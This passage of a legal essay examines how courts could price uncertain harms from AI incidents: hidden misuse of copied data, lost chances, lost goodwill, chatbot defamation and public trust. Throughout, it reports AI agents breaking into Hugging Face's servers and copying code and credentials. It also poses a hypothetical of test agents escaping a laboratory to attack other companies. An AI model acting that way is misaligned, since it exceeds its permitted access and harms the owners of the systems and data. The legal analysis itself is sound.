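This ruling recognised the fear of misuse as a harm in itself, one that claimants already suffer and can describe from their own experience. It did not make misuse easier to prove, and the fear must have some basis. In January 2024 the same court considered a case in which an electronics shop had handed a customer's paperwork to the wrong person. An employee got it back within half an hour, and apparently nobody had read it. The court held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse was not enough.

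In November 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a temporary loss of control over personal data is damage, even if the data is not misused and there is no other noticeable consequence, according to Baker Tilly's *Non-material damages* (2024). In that case, unknown people had used Facebook's search function to collect data about more than 500 million users, which then appeared online. The court suggested about €100 for the loss of control alone. heise online reported that many users had asked for €1,000 or more, and that the case went back to an appeals court in Cologne.

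The sum is small for each person, but Taylor Wessing (2025) calculated that claims by all six million affected German users would come to €600 million. That total would be the same whether criminals had defrauded 50,000 of those users or none, though anyone who could prove a fraud could claim more.

German courts have since set limits. The OLG Nürnberg's *Kein immaterieller Schadensersatz bei Datenschutzverstoß bzgl. Fantasienamen* (2025) refused damages to a user whose leaked phone number could be linked only to an invented name. English law has moved towards the European position. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court rejected a claim for several million iPhone users based on loss of control without proof of individual harm. But in 2025 the Court of Appeal revived claims by hundreds of police officers whose pension statements had gone to old addresses, even though most could not show that anyone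 had opened the envelopes. The officers would still have to prove their fears were reasonable.

Another part of the German ruling may be more useful for hidden misuse. The court allowed a declaration that Facebook must compensate the claimant for future damage (Taylor Wessing, 2024). If someone misuses the data in 2030, the claimant will not have to prove the breach again. American claimants usually get only one lawsuit for each wrong, so they must either sue before they know of any misuse or wait and risk missing the deadline.

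The GDPR compensates people, not companies, so Hugging Face could not use these rulings to claim for its copied code. It would have to identify a harm to itself that exists whether or not anyone misused the code.

### Charging the wrongdoer for the search

One such harm is the cost of investigating whether any damage occurred. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue for losses, which it defines to include the reasonable cost of responding to an offence and "conducting a damage assessment". Most claimants must show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. In *EF Cultural Travel v. Explorica* (2001), a travel company had paid about $21,000 to find out whether a competitor's data-gathering program had compromised its website. A federal appeals court counted the money as a loss even though the program had caused no physical damage. In a later case, Facebook recovered about $80,000,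 based largely on the time its employees had spent investigating and blocking another company's access.

California Penal Code section 502 is even clearer. It lets the owner of a computer system recover money reasonably and necessarily spent to verify that the system or its data "was or was not altered, damaged, or deleted by the access". A company that searches carefully and finds nothing can therefore still recover the cost of the search, and it has invoices to prove that it spent the money and how much.

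Hugging Face would have trouble suing under these statutes because both require deliberate or knowing access, and the federal act also excludes civil claims for negligent software design. In *When AI Becomes The Hacker*, Zick (2026) thinks negligence may fit the facts better. A negligence claimant can generally recover the reasonable cost of limiting the harm, subject to the usual restrictions on purely economic loss.

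The statutes also may not cover every kind of checking. The Supreme Court has read the federal definition as concerned with technological harm to computers and data. That covers a scan of Hugging Face's servers, but it may not cover a year spent searching the internet for copies of its code. California's provision covers the cost of checking whether data was altered, damaged or deleted. It doesn't mention copied data, but its wording that damages "include" these costs leaves room for others.

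Individuals have had less success in claiming for precautions. The Fourth Circuit held that the hours the insurer's customers had spent checking their accounts did not give them standing, because they had not shown that further misuse was imminent. Hinshaw's *Navigating Standing Considerations in Data Breach Class Actions* describes a 2022 case in which McDonald's customers who had spent money to guard against fraud failed for a similar reason. The courts worry that claimants could otherwise create an injury by spending money to guard against a remote risk. Hugging Face's position is stronger because somebody had broken into its servers, and any responsible company would have examined them.

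Courts have been more generous to people exposed to poisons. In *Potter v. Firestone* (1993), toxic waste from a tyre factory had reached the drinking water of four people, none of whom had cancer. The Supreme Court of California held that they could generally recover for their fear of cancer only if they were more likely than not to develop it. But they could recover the cost of regular medical tests without showing this, if the exposure had made the tests necessary. The same approach would suit people whose data an agent has copied, since monitoring can catch some misuse early and its cost is easy to prove.

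The cost of checking for misuse is a poor measure of the harm. It might cost $20,000 to establish that an agent copied a file worth $100 million, and $500,000 to establish that it copied nothing important. The checking cost is also of little use as a measure if the search cannot find the kind of misuse the owner fears.

### From a beauty contest to a copied file

A more ambitious approach is to treat the chance itself as something of value. In *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), the English Court of Appeal considered a contest run by Seymour Hicks, a theatre manager. About 6,000 women entered, and newspaper readers voted for their favourites. Hicks was to interview the 50 finalists and give 12 of them three years of paid stage work. Miss Chaplin reached the final, but her invitation to the interview arrived too late for her to attend.

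Nobody could know whether Hicks would have chosen Chaplin. He argued that she could therefore prove no loss, but the jury awarded her £100 and the Court of Appeal upheld the award. The prizes ranged from £3 to £5 a week, so the average prize was worth £624 over three years. With 12 prizes for 50 finalists, each finalist's chance was worth about £150 if all were equally likely to win. The jury may have awarded less because the winners had to work for their money, while Chaplin was free to earn a living elsewhere.

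The case may not overcome the objection about zero, even though Miss Chaplin probably would have won nothing. She had certainly lost her place in the final, and that place had a value before anyone knew the result. The court could therefore treat the lost opportunity as the fact of damage and the odds of winning as part of the amount.

Courts have been reluctant to apply this reasoning to events that have already happened. In *Hotson v East Berkshire* (1987), a boy injured his hip in a fall and a hospital failed to diagnose the injury for five days. The trial judge found a 75% chance that the fall had already made his disability inevitable, and awarded him a quarter of the full damages. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, overturned the award. It held that whether the hip could still be saved when he reached the hospital was a question about the past, and that he had failed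 to prove treatment would more likely than not have helped.

In *Malec v JC Hutton* (1990), the High Court of Australia distinguished past events from future and hypothetical ones. A past event either happened or did not, so a court that finds it more likely than not treats it as certain. For future events, and for what would have happened without the wrong, the court adjusts the damages to match the probability. For example, a person who has proved a head injury can receive an extra sum for a 10% risk of later epilepsy.

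This produces an odd result for copied data. A 10% chance that a rival has already used the code adds nothing to the award, but a 10% chance that a rival will use it next year could increase the award if the owner has already proved some other damage from the intrusion, such as the cost of the response. The owner may not know which situation it is in.

American courts have mostly confined damages for a lost chance to medical cases. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a doctor failed to diagnose stomach cancer when the patient still had a 37.5% chance of survival. The highest court in Massachusetts upheld an award of 37.5% of the $875,000 that the jury thought his death had cost his family. A California appeals court rejected this approach in 1991, so a claimant there would have to persuade the courts both to accept it and to extend it to data misuse.

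### A 10% chance of a $50 million loss

Suppose an AI agent copies a company's unreleased designs. If a competitor obtained and used them, the company lost $50 million. Experts for both sides put the chance that a competitor did so at 10%. The company has spent $400,000 on an initial investigation, which could not establish whether it happened. The last column of the table shows what would change if the chance were 60%.

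| Approach | Award at 10% | Award at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing proof | $0 | $50 million |
| Probability weighting | $5 million | $30 million |
| Checking costs only | $400,000 | $400,000 |

A court that presumed misuse until the defendant disproved it would award $50 million in both cases, because the defendant cannot find out what the competitor did. If the probability of misuse is 10%, that award is ten times the expected loss. The presumption in *Armory* was much less dangerous because the goldsmith had the jewel and could have produced it to rebut the presumption.

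Suppose ten companies suffer the same type of intrusion and a competitor has used the designs of exactly one. Weighting makes the defendants pay $50 million in total, which equals the actual loss. But each company receives $5 million, so nine are paid for a loss they never suffered and the tenth is $45 million short. All-or-nothing proof awards nothing to any of them, which is wrong only for the tenth. Paying only for the checks costs the defendants $4 million and still leaves the tenth company with no compensation for its designs.

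A better search can reduce these errors. Suppose a search detects 80% of misuse and never raises a false alarm, and ten out of 100 companies in this position have suffered misuse. The search identifies eight of them, and each can then prove its full $50 million loss. The other two are among the 92 companies with a clean result. Each of the 92 therefore has about a 2.2% chance of having suffered misuse, and a weighted award would fall from $5 million to about $1.1 million. The total paid for misuse is still $500 million, but $400 million of it now goes to the eight companies that can prove a competitor harmed them.

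That is a good reason to make the defendant pay for a proper search first, and to consider weighting only for the doubt that remains. The search should still be proportionate. A company should not spend $10 million looking for a loss whose expected value is $5 million, unless the search would also help it prevent further harm.

The Fourth Circuit touched on the same arithmetic in the insurance case. Under its precedent, a plaintiff seeking an order against future misuse must show a risk of more than 33%, and Meal thinks the threshold should be 50%. Under either threshold, a 10% risk of losing $50 million is too small, but a 60% risk of losing $50 is large enough. In a footnote, the court acknowledged that a "substantial risk" might depend on the size of the harm as well as its probability, but took no position. A test that considered both would make more sense for rare and very expensive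 AI incidents.

The harder problem is estimating the 10% probability. Both sides accepted it in the example, but in a real lawsuit the company's expert might say 40% and the defendant's 1%, giving weighted awards of $20 million and $500,000. Neither expert would have much data on how often competitors use stolen designs, because successful misuse is rarely discovered.

### Proof across a group

Better data may exist if an incident affects many people. Suppose an agent copies the access credentials of 100,000 users. In a normal year, criminals take over about 1,000 of these users' accounts, at an average cost of $2,000 each. In the year after the incident, they take over 1,500. If nothing else has changed, the incident caused about 500 of these takeovers and about $1 million of harm.

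The fact of damage is now clear for the group, but nobody knows which 500 of the 1,500 victims were harmed by the intrusion. Each has a one in three chance of being among them, so under all-or-nothing proof they would all lose. If the number of takeovers had risen to 2,500, the chance would be 60% and all the victims would win, receiving $5 million for an intrusion that had caused only $3 million of harm. In 1984, the law professor David Rosenberg proposed that defendants in toxic exposure cases pay for the total harm they caused, with the money divided among everyone who might be a victim. Under his approach, each of these 1,500 users would receive about $667.

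This method suits some AI harms particularly well. Suppose a company screens job applications with a biased model that rejects 1,200 qualified women, when a fair model would have rejected 1,000. The 200 extra rejections are easy to count, but it may be impossible to tell which women would otherwise have been accepted. Running the applications through a corrected model would not identify them, because two equally fair models can reject different people. If the original model's output is partly random, even that model might give different results on a second run.

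American class actions, in which a few claimants sue for a large group, are the obvious setting for such evidence, but *TransUnion* requires every member to have standing in order to recover damages. In *Healy v. Milliman, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that once a court has approved a class, all its members must offer evidence of injury before trial. They can rely on indirect evidence. Mondaq's *Class Standing Redux* explains that mismatched social security numbers could support an inference that a company had attached the wrong medical records to people's reports. In May the Ninth Circuit (2026) confirmed, in a case against the retailer Fred Meyer, that only one named claimant needs standing for a court to approve a class.

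The Supreme Court has avoided deciding whether a class may include people who suffered no injury. It dismissed a case on the question in June 2025, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *U.S. Supreme Court declines to address class certification for uninjured members* (2025). In March 2026, it declined to hear the dispute covered in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Painters and Allied Trades District Council 82 Health Care Fund v. Takeda*, which raised the same question and also asked whether representative evidence can prove a fact that differs from person to person.

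The 1,500 users in the example could at least show that somebody had taken over their accounts. They would struggle to prove that the intrusion was the cause, because a one-in-three chance does not meet the ordinary standard. *Tyson Foods* would not help them. The pork workers in that case had all done the same kind of unpaid work, and the average helped to show how much, but an average cannot identify which users the intrusion harmed. The users could recover only if a court accepted Rosenberg's proposal or a legislature adopted it.

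Group evidence also requires large numbers and a stable baseline. If the agent had copied only 1,000 credentials, the normal figure would be ten takeovers a year. A rise to 15 would be the same percentage increase, but chance alone would produce 15 or more in about one year out of 12. A second data breach in the same year could make even the larger comparison useless. Users whose tokens the July agents copied might one day be able to compare themselves with users whose tokens the agents did not copy. The four private code repositories are too few for a similar comparison to reveal a pattern.

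## Lost trust: proving and pricing damage to reputation and goodwill

Lost trust is easier to study than the secret use of a copied file because a company can see its customers leave. But an AI incident can damage the trust of several groups, and only some of that damage falls on someone who could sue for it.

### Who can sue over lost trust

The intrusion hurt OpenAI's standing. Forlini (2026) reported in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* that by early August the company had used 3 million hours of processor time, worth between $4 million and $15 million, to investigate it. She also expected the company's handling of the affair to affect its share price at its initial public offering. OpenAI caused these losses itself, so nobody owes it compensation. Its investors could sue if the company had misled them about its safeguards, but their claim would be for the misleading statements,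 not the intrusion.

Hugging Face would be the claimant for its own lost customers. Its main legal obstacle is the rule against recovering purely economic loss in negligence, which defeated claims by the businesses near the Aliso Canyon gas leak. The rule can allow some losses from an accident and bar others, as in the English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972). Builders cut the power cable to a steel factory while it had metal in the furnace. The factory recovered £368 for the damaged metal and £400 for the profit it would have made on it. It did not recover the £1,767 it would have earned from four more melts during the power cut, because that loss did not follow from damage to its property.

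Courts draw the line there because economic losses spread easily from one business to the next. The American judge Benjamin Cardozo warned in 1931 of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". California makes an exception if the defendant had a special relationship with the claimant. In 1979 its supreme court let an airport restaurant sue a builder hired by the restaurant's landlord, after the builder's slow work disrupted its business. A company that merely relied on Hugging Face's platform would struggle to show such a relationship with OpenAI.

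Revenue that Hugging Face lost while it rebuilt its servers resembles the £400. The loss of customers who left after reading about the break-in is harder to classify. OpenAI would say they left because of the news, and Hugging Face would say there would have been no news if somebody hadn't interfered with its machines. Hugging Face seems to have the better argument. A rival platform that lost nervous customers in the same week but had no intrusion itself would probably have no claim.

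People and companies can also sue directly for damage to their reputation under defamation law, but only if somebody has published a false statement about them. The reports that AI agents had broken into Hugging Face were true, so they cannot support a defamation claim.

### Putting a price on lost customers

Goodwill is the value a business has because its customers are likely to come back. The most direct way to price a loss of goodwill is to compare how many customers left with a forecast of how many would have left anyway. An expert needs renewal records, the profit on each customer and, ideally, a forecast that the company made before the incident, when it had no lawsuit in mind.

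The expert must also estimate how long each customer would have stayed, and small differences here have large effects. Suppose a lost customer would have brought in $10,000 of profit at the end of each year, with an 80% chance of renewing each time, and the expert discounts future money by 10% a year. The customer's value is the annual profit times the renewal rate, divided by one plus the discount rate minus the renewal rate:

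$10,000 × 0.8 ÷ (1 + 0.1 − 0.8) = about $26,700

At a 90% renewal rate, the answer is $45,000. Two experts who agree on every departure could therefore still differ by almost 70%.

Renewal records also omit people who would have become customers but never signed up. And some customers may leave because they learned from an incident that a platform really was less secure than it seemed. The agents got in through flaws in Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI would object to paying for the loss of customers who left over those flaws.

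A comparison with similar companies, like the one with the Maryland cinema in *Bigelow*, avoids relying on the claimant's own forecast. It requires a company in the same market that the incident did not affect, but a loss of trust in one company usually affects its rivals too. If 100 of Hugging Face's customers moved to a rival, the comparison would count both Hugging Face's loss and the rival's gain, showing a loss of 200 customers, twice the real one. If customers instead became wary of all such platforms, the rival would lose some too, and the comparison would understate the loss.

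For a company with publicly traded shares, an expert can run an event study, which measures how far the share price moved when the news came out, after allowing for movements in the market. For example, a company worth $10 billion might have shares that normally move 1.2% for every 1% move in the market. If the market rises 1% on the day of the news and the shares fall 0.8%, they have done two percentage points worse than expected, a loss of $200 million.

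The expert must then check whether a gap of that size is unusual. If the standard deviation of the daily gap is 1.5 points, the gap must reach about 2.9 points, or $290 million, before statisticians would conventionally treat it as more than chance. The $200 million loss would fail this test even if it was real, and a $20 million loss would be far too small to distinguish from normal daily variation.

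Only part of even a clear fall in the share price reflects lost trust, because investors also expect repair bills, fines and lawsuits. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined 585 American companies that regulators had accused of misstating their accounts. It subtracted the legal penalties and the effect of correcting the accounts from the fall in share value, and attributed the rest to reputation. That remainder was more than seven times the penalties. But when Karpoff and other colleagues studied companies that had broken environmental laws, the falls were about the same size as the penalties, which left almost nothing for reputation. Perhaps investors expect customers to punish a company that cheats them much more than one that harms strangers. Because the results differ so much, an expert cannot apply a percentage from one kind of scandal to another.

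Hugging Face had no publicly traded shares in July 2026, so it could not use an event study. It might instead claim the cost of winning trust back. In a 1977 case, the tyre maker Goodyear had spent about $9.7 million advertising a tyre called Bigfoot, although a much smaller company, Big O, already sold one under nearly the same name. A federal appeals court took 28% of that spending, because Big O had dealers in 14 of the 50 states. It then took a quarter of the result, because the Federal Trade Commission usually made misleading advertisers spend a quarter of their advertising budget on corrections. Big O received $678,302 in compensation, although nobody had measured the harm. The calculation would be simpler if Hugging Face had paid for a campaign to reassure its customers, though the cost of a campaign may be well above or below the value of the trust it restores.

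### What Nvidia's $12.9 billion can show

On 3 September, seven weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy the company for $12.9303 billion, as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* that the price was about 86 times Hugging Face's annualised revenue of $150 million. Investors had valued the company at $4.5 billion in 2023.

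OpenAI would show these figures to a jury. A sophisticated buyer knew about the intrusion and still offered almost three times the earlier valuation, so Hugging Face could not plausibly claim that the intrusion had ruined its business.

But the price does not show that the loss was zero, because nobody knows what Nvidia would have paid if the intrusion had never happened. If it would have paid $13.5 billion, the intrusion cost the sellers about $570 million. The 2023 valuation is too old to help. *Nvidia buys Hugging Face, OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Astra* (Nusca, 2026) reports that Hugging Face turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia in 2025, but that offer also tells us little, because the founders refused it to stay independent. Nvidia also had its own reasons to pay a high price. Some of its biggest customers are designing their own chips, and it wants the business of people who use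 the open models on Hugging Face's platform.

The exact figure also appears to be a joke. In Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, the hugging-face emoji is 129303. The last few digits of the price therefore probably had nothing to do with valuation, and no one could detect a loss of a few million dollars in a price chosen this way.

Multiplying lost revenue by 86 would be worse than ignoring the sale. The table assumes that the intrusion drove away customers who provided 2% of Hugging Face's revenue, or $3 million a year, and that 70% of that revenue was profit. The second and third rows use the renewal formula above.

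| Method | Loss |
|---|---|
| One year's lost profit | $2.1 million |
| Future profit, 80% renewal rate | $5.6 million |
| Future profit, 90% renewal rate | $9.45 million |
| Lost revenue times 86 | $258 million |

A court could choose among the first three figures after hearing evidence about renewals. The last figure is different because a buyer who pays 86 times revenue is paying mainly for customers the company does not have yet.

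The sale also makes it harder to tell why customers left. Reports of a deal began about a week before Nvidia confirmed it, so there were only about six weeks when customers knew of the intrusion but not of the sale. If Hugging Face's business customers sign up for a year at a time, roughly one in nine would have come up for renewal in that period. A customer who left in October may have done so because they didn't want to use a platform owned by Nvidia.

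If Nvidia did pay less because of the intrusion, the shareholders who sold bore the loss, but shareholders usually cannot sue over harm to their company. The claim would normally stay with Hugging Face and come under Nvidia's control. OpenAI has been one of Nvidia's major customers, so Nvidia may not be eager to pursue it.

### False statements about people and companies

Damage to a person's reputation is hard to prove because there is no customer renewal rate to measure it by, and acquaintances who think less of someone rarely say so. Judges therefore developed presumed damages, which let a jury compensate the victim of a serious defamation, such as a false accusation of a crime, without proof that anyone believed the statement. Presumed damages go beyond both versions of the wrongdoer rule because the court presumes the fact of damage as well as the amount.

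The U.S. Supreme Court restricted presumed damages for defamation in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974). Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer, had represented the family of a young man killed by a policeman. A magazine falsely called Gertz a communist and implied that he had a criminal record. Justice Lewis Powell described presumed damages as "an oddity of tort law" and worried that juries would use them to punish unpopular opinions. The court held that a private person in Gertz's position could receive presumed damages only by proving actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Without such proof, he could still recover for actual injury, including humiliation, distress and damage to his standing in the community, and he did not need evidence of its dollar value. At a second trial, the jury awarded him $100,000 in compensation and $300,000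 in punitive damages.

*Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985) restored presumed damages for private matters. A credit-reporting agency had told five subscribers that Greenmoss, a Vermont building contractor, was bankrupt. A 17-year-old student, paid by the agency to review court filings, had attributed a former employee's bankruptcy to the company. A jury awarded $50,000 in compensation and $300,000 in punitive damages. The Supreme Court upheld both awards without requiring proof of actual malice, because the confidential credit report was not a matter of public concern.

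Powell, who wrote the leading opinion, explained that loss may be impossible to prove even when it is "all but certain that serious harm has resulted in fact". Presumed damages are therefore closer to the ordinary wrongdoer rule than they first appear. A bank that reads that a builder is bankrupt will very probably hesitate to lend to it, so the doubt is mainly about the amount. The argument is much weaker if nobody believed the statement.

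Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) describes the first American defamation ruling on a chatbot. ChatGPT had told a journalist, Frederick Riehl, that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Riehl had the complaint and a press release about the lawsuit, and within an hour and a half he had established that the answer was wrong. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on several grounds. It found that a reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the answer as fact and that Walters had no evidence of negligence. Walters also asked for presumed damages, but the court held that he had rebutted the presumption by admitting in testimony that the answer had not harmed him.

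Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that false AI statements about him circulated much more widely. He first sued Meta over statements by its chatbot, and the company settled in 2025 for an undisclosed sum and made him an adviser. He then sued Google, whose AI tools had allegedly accused him of sexual assault and invented a criminal record for him. In July 2026, Judge Adams refused to dismiss the claim (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026). Google had argued that the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, required him to plead facts showing damage. Delaware law does not require proof of financial loss for the most serious types of defamation. The ruling lets the case continue but awards no money.

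Starbuck's evidence of the size of the audience is output from Google's AI. He says the output put the number of users given false information about him at 2,843,917. Google replied that this output is unreliable, since Starbuck's whole complaint is that the AI makes things up. The objection is fair, but Google is the party most likely to have records of what its AI told people. If a court found Google liable and the company had withheld those records, the reasoning in *Armory* would support assuming a large audience, but it would not show how many of those people believed what they read.

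*Greenmoss* might help private individuals more than public figures like Starbuck. If a chatbot wrongly tells one landlord that an applicant has unpaid debts, the statement resembles a credit report more than a magazine article. An American court could treat it as a private matter and allow presumed damages without proof of malice, which would be hard to prove for a statement that no employee wrote or read. But some states have abandoned presumed damages altogether, so the result would depend on where the applicant sued.

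Companies may have better evidence of their losses. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google because an AI summary in its search results falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* notes that the company wants more than $100 million and alleges in its complaint that customers cancelled contracts after the false statement. 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦* (2026), a Taiwanese survey of AI defamation disputes, reports that the company put its losses for 2024 alone at $24.7 million. The survey had found no ruling on the merits by mid-November.

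To support a claim for customers who never called, in addition to the cancelled contracts, Wolf River would need to compare its sales with its earlier sales or with those of other solar companies in the state. That comparison might support the $24.7 million or reduce it considerably. Solar companies can also lose business because of interest rates and subsidies, so a court would first have to exclude those effects.

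Germany's best-known ruling on the subject set no damages. In May 2026 a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop repeating claims in its AI summaries that linked two publishers to subscription scams. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements. It found that most of the factual accusations could seriously harm the publishers' business, so Google had to prove them true, and it could not. The publishers had the burden of proof for a milder statement, that they worked with a debt collector, and they lost on that point.

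The Munich court thus used the seriousness of the likely harm to decide who had to prove the truth, not to estimate a loss. The publishers had asked only for an injunction, which German courts can grant without finding fault. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, but the publishers would not receive the money. The order is provisional (TCI Rechtsanwälte, *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*), and Google said it planned to appeal (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*).

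### Public trust in AI

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has argued that AI developers should compensate society as well as individuals for harm. If an incident makes ten million people slightly less willing to use a helpful medical tool, the total harm could be greater than what Hugging Face lost. Each person's loss would be too small to be worth suing over, so without a collective claim the developer would pay nothing for that harm.

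Governments have made claims for widely shared losses before. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, researchers working for the state asked American households what they would pay to prevent another such spill. The median answer was about $31, which gave an estimate of $2.8 billion across some 90 million households. By the time the researchers reported, Exxon had settled the civil claims of the state and federal governments for $900 million.

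Researchers could run the same kind of survey about trust in AI, but people's answers to such questions vary much less with quantity than prices do. In another study from that period, one group offered an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds from oil, a second offered $78 to save 20,000, and a third offered $88 to save 200,000. People who offer about the same amount for 2,000 birds as for 200,000 are unlikely to put a sensible price on a small change in how much everyone trusts AI.

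Federal law also makes governments the trustees of natural resources such as Alaska's coast, and they can spend the money they recover on restoring habitats. Public trust in AI has no such trustee. California's attorney general can sue OpenAI on the state's behalf, but he has not asked for the value of lost trust in his lawsuit.

Courts award damages for injuries and rumours even though money cannot undo them. The common objection that damages cannot return the public as a whole to its previous position is therefore not convincing on its own. It is harder to decide what the right position would be. If people trusted AI agents too much before July 2026, the intrusion corrected a mistake, and making OpenAI pay for the whole fall in trust would treat a reasonable worry as an injury. Defamation law avoids this difficulty by compensating only for false statements. To calculate damages for lost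 public trust, someone would first have to work out how much people ought to trust AI.

The estimation version therefore suits companies that have lost paying customers, provided they have renewal records and a period in which little else changed. Wolf River may meet those conditions for at least part of its claim. Hugging Face could probably meet them for a few million dollars, if its records from July and August show unusual customer departures, but not for any share of the $12.9 billion. An individual could use the same method for a lost job or contract. For the rest of the damage to a reputation, the jury would have to choose a figure with much less evidence than the two cinemas' accounts provided in *Bigelow*.

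## Is the rule fair, and does it deter carelessness?

A jury with little evidence will sometimes make a defendant pay for harm that never happened. Defenders of the wrongdoer rule accept this because they think it is fairer for the wrongdoer to pay too much than for the victim to receive too little. They also fear that companies would take too little care if hard-to-measure harm cost them nothing.

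### Why the wrongdoer should bear the uncertainty

The fairness argument behind *Armory* and *Bigelow* runs roughly as follows:

1. The defendant has harmed the claimant, but nobody can establish the exact loss. Someone must therefore bear the risk that the award is wrong.
2. The claimant did not create the uncertainty.
3. The defendant created it by committing the wrong.
4. It is fairer for a wrongdoer to bear a risk it created than for an innocent person to bear it.
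5. The defendant should therefore bear the risk.

This is a convincing reason to award the claimant something, but a weaker reason to award the most the claimant could have lost, because a court can also divide the risk. The hypothetical hosting company lost between $2 million and $20 million, so an award of $9 million may be too high or too low, and each side bears some of the uncertainty. Justifying $20 million requires the further premise that an innocent claimant should bear no risk at all, however much the defendant might overpay. Few judges have gone that far, even against the phone hackers.

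The argument also assumes that the defendant did something wrong, which may not be true under strict liability. A court that follows Lior, for example, could hold a developer liable for an agent that the developer supervised well. Stone (2025), in *Rights, Remedies, and Normative Uncertainty about Justice*, observes that private liability often fails to track genuine wrongdoing. Even negligence law holds everyone to the standard of a reasonable person of average abilities, which some people find much harder to meet than others do.

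A different reason to make the careful developer pay is that it chose to run the agent and hoped to profit from it, so it should also cover the harm the agent does to others. But this justifies an award only for the harm the agent probably caused. An award at the top of the range would exceed that, with no misconduct to justify the difference. A developer that withheld its logs would have a weaker objection to the higher award, because it would be at fault for withholding them.

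Trivial mistakes with enormous possible consequences are harder cases. Suppose an engineer leaves one permission switched on for an afternoon, and an agent uses it to copy a file. The owner may have lost $10,000 or $500 million. Courts do not normally reduce compensation because a mistake was small, and a driver who looks away for a second and hits a pedestrian may have to pay for a lifetime of care. But the court can see the pedestrian's injuries, whereas most of the $500 million loss may never have occurred. The Delaware court in *SIGA* was more willing to accept weak proof against a company that had acted in bad faith, and a similar distinction seems sensible here. A merely careless defendant would pay a best estimate of the loss, and a court would award more only if the defendant had behaved badly.

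Stone argues that an award larger than the loss is not always a windfall for the claimant. If someone uses another person's property for profit without asking, she would make the trespasser liable for the whole benefit, even if the owner lost less, because the owner also lost the chance to negotiate. Hugging Face lost a similar chance when OpenAI's agents used its servers. But nobody at OpenAI planned that, and for harm done through carelessness Stone recommends an objective measure of the harm, such as a market price where one exists.

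She also sees a court's award as a fair starting point for working out what one side owes the other. Delangue's requests for computing power and agent traces were an attempt to settle in roughly that way. The top of the range would be a poor starting point for a careless defendant, because it would give the claimant nearly everything before the discussion began.

### How the award affects precautions

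The deterrence argument is about what the next company will do. A company that cares only about money will take a precaution if:

cost of the precaution < fall in the probability of an accident × expected award

A company deciding whether to take a precaution compares the cost with the damages it would avoid paying. This resembles the Hand formula, which the American judge Learned Hand used in 1947 to explain negligence, except that Hand compared the cost with the harm the precaution would prevent. The two comparisons give the same result only if damages equal the harm on average.

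Suppose a laboratory tests how well its agents can break into computers, and each test carries a 10% chance that they escape and attack another company. An attack causes $2 million in response costs, which the victim can prove with invoices. It also causes lost trust and hidden misuse that no court can measure. The true size of this further harm is $5 million in eight attacks out of ten and $30 million in the other two, an average of $10 million. The laboratory is strictly liable and every victim sues.

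The laboratory can install monitoring, then isolate the test on machines that cannot reach the internet, then have a person review every command. The last three columns of the table show how much each step would reduce expected damages if courts priced the unmeasured harm at zero, at its average or at the top of its range.

| Precaution | Cost per test | Chance of an attack | Zero ($2 million award) | Average ($12 million award) | Top ($32 million award) |
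|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | $80,000 | falls from 10% to 4% | $120,000 | $720,000 | $1,920,000 |
| Isolation | $240,000 | falls from 4% to 1% | $60,000 | $360,000 | $960,000 |
| Human review | $200,000 | falls from 1% to 0.1% | $18,000 | $108,000 | $288,000 |

If courts ignore the unmeasured harm, the laboratory pays only for monitoring. It skips isolation, which would have cost $240,000 and prevented $360,000 of harm. If they award the average, it pays for isolation too. If they award the top of the range, it also spends $200,000 on human review to prevent $108,000 of harm.

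The award also affects whether the laboratory runs the test. With average awards, it spends $320,000 on precautions and expects to pay $120,000 in damages, so it will run any test worth more than $440,000 to it. Top-of-range awards raise that total to $552,000, so the laboratory cancels a worthwhile test valued at $500,000. If courts ignore the unmeasured harm, the total falls to $160,000, and the laboratory will run a test worth $200,000 even though the test costs the laboratory and its potential victims $560,000 together.

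If only half of all attacks lead to a judgment because some victims never sue, a laboratory facing a $12 million award expects to pay an average of $6 million per attack, and it again skips isolation. A $32 million award raises that average to $16 million, which happens to produce the right precautions. An inflated award can therefore make up for the wrongdoers who escape liability, but a judge who does not know how many escape cannot tell whether the award is inflated by the right amount.

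### When accuracy is wasted

In this example, courts would not make anyone safer by measuring each victim's loss exactly. The laboratory would pay $7 million after eight attacks in ten and $32 million after the other two, which still averages $12 million. Since it cannot tell beforehand how harmful an attack will be, it would take the same precautions.

Kaplow and Shavell (1996) showed in *Accuracy in the Assessment of Damages* that measuring harm accurately cannot influence injurers who did not know how much harm they might cause when they chose their precautions. For deterring these injurers, a court does as well by awarding the correct average harm. Each side still gains from pushing the award in its own direction, so the two sides together often spend more on proving damages than the added accuracy is worth to anyone else.

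Kaplow (2015), in *Information and the Aim of Adjudication*, explains that whether accurate damages affect behavior depends on what injurers know. A careless driver cannot foresee whom he will hit or what that person earns, so expert evidence about the victim's future wages has no effect on how people drive. But a company considering breaking a contract may know its partner's business well. If damages match the actual loss, it will break the contract when the loss is small and keep it when the loss is large.

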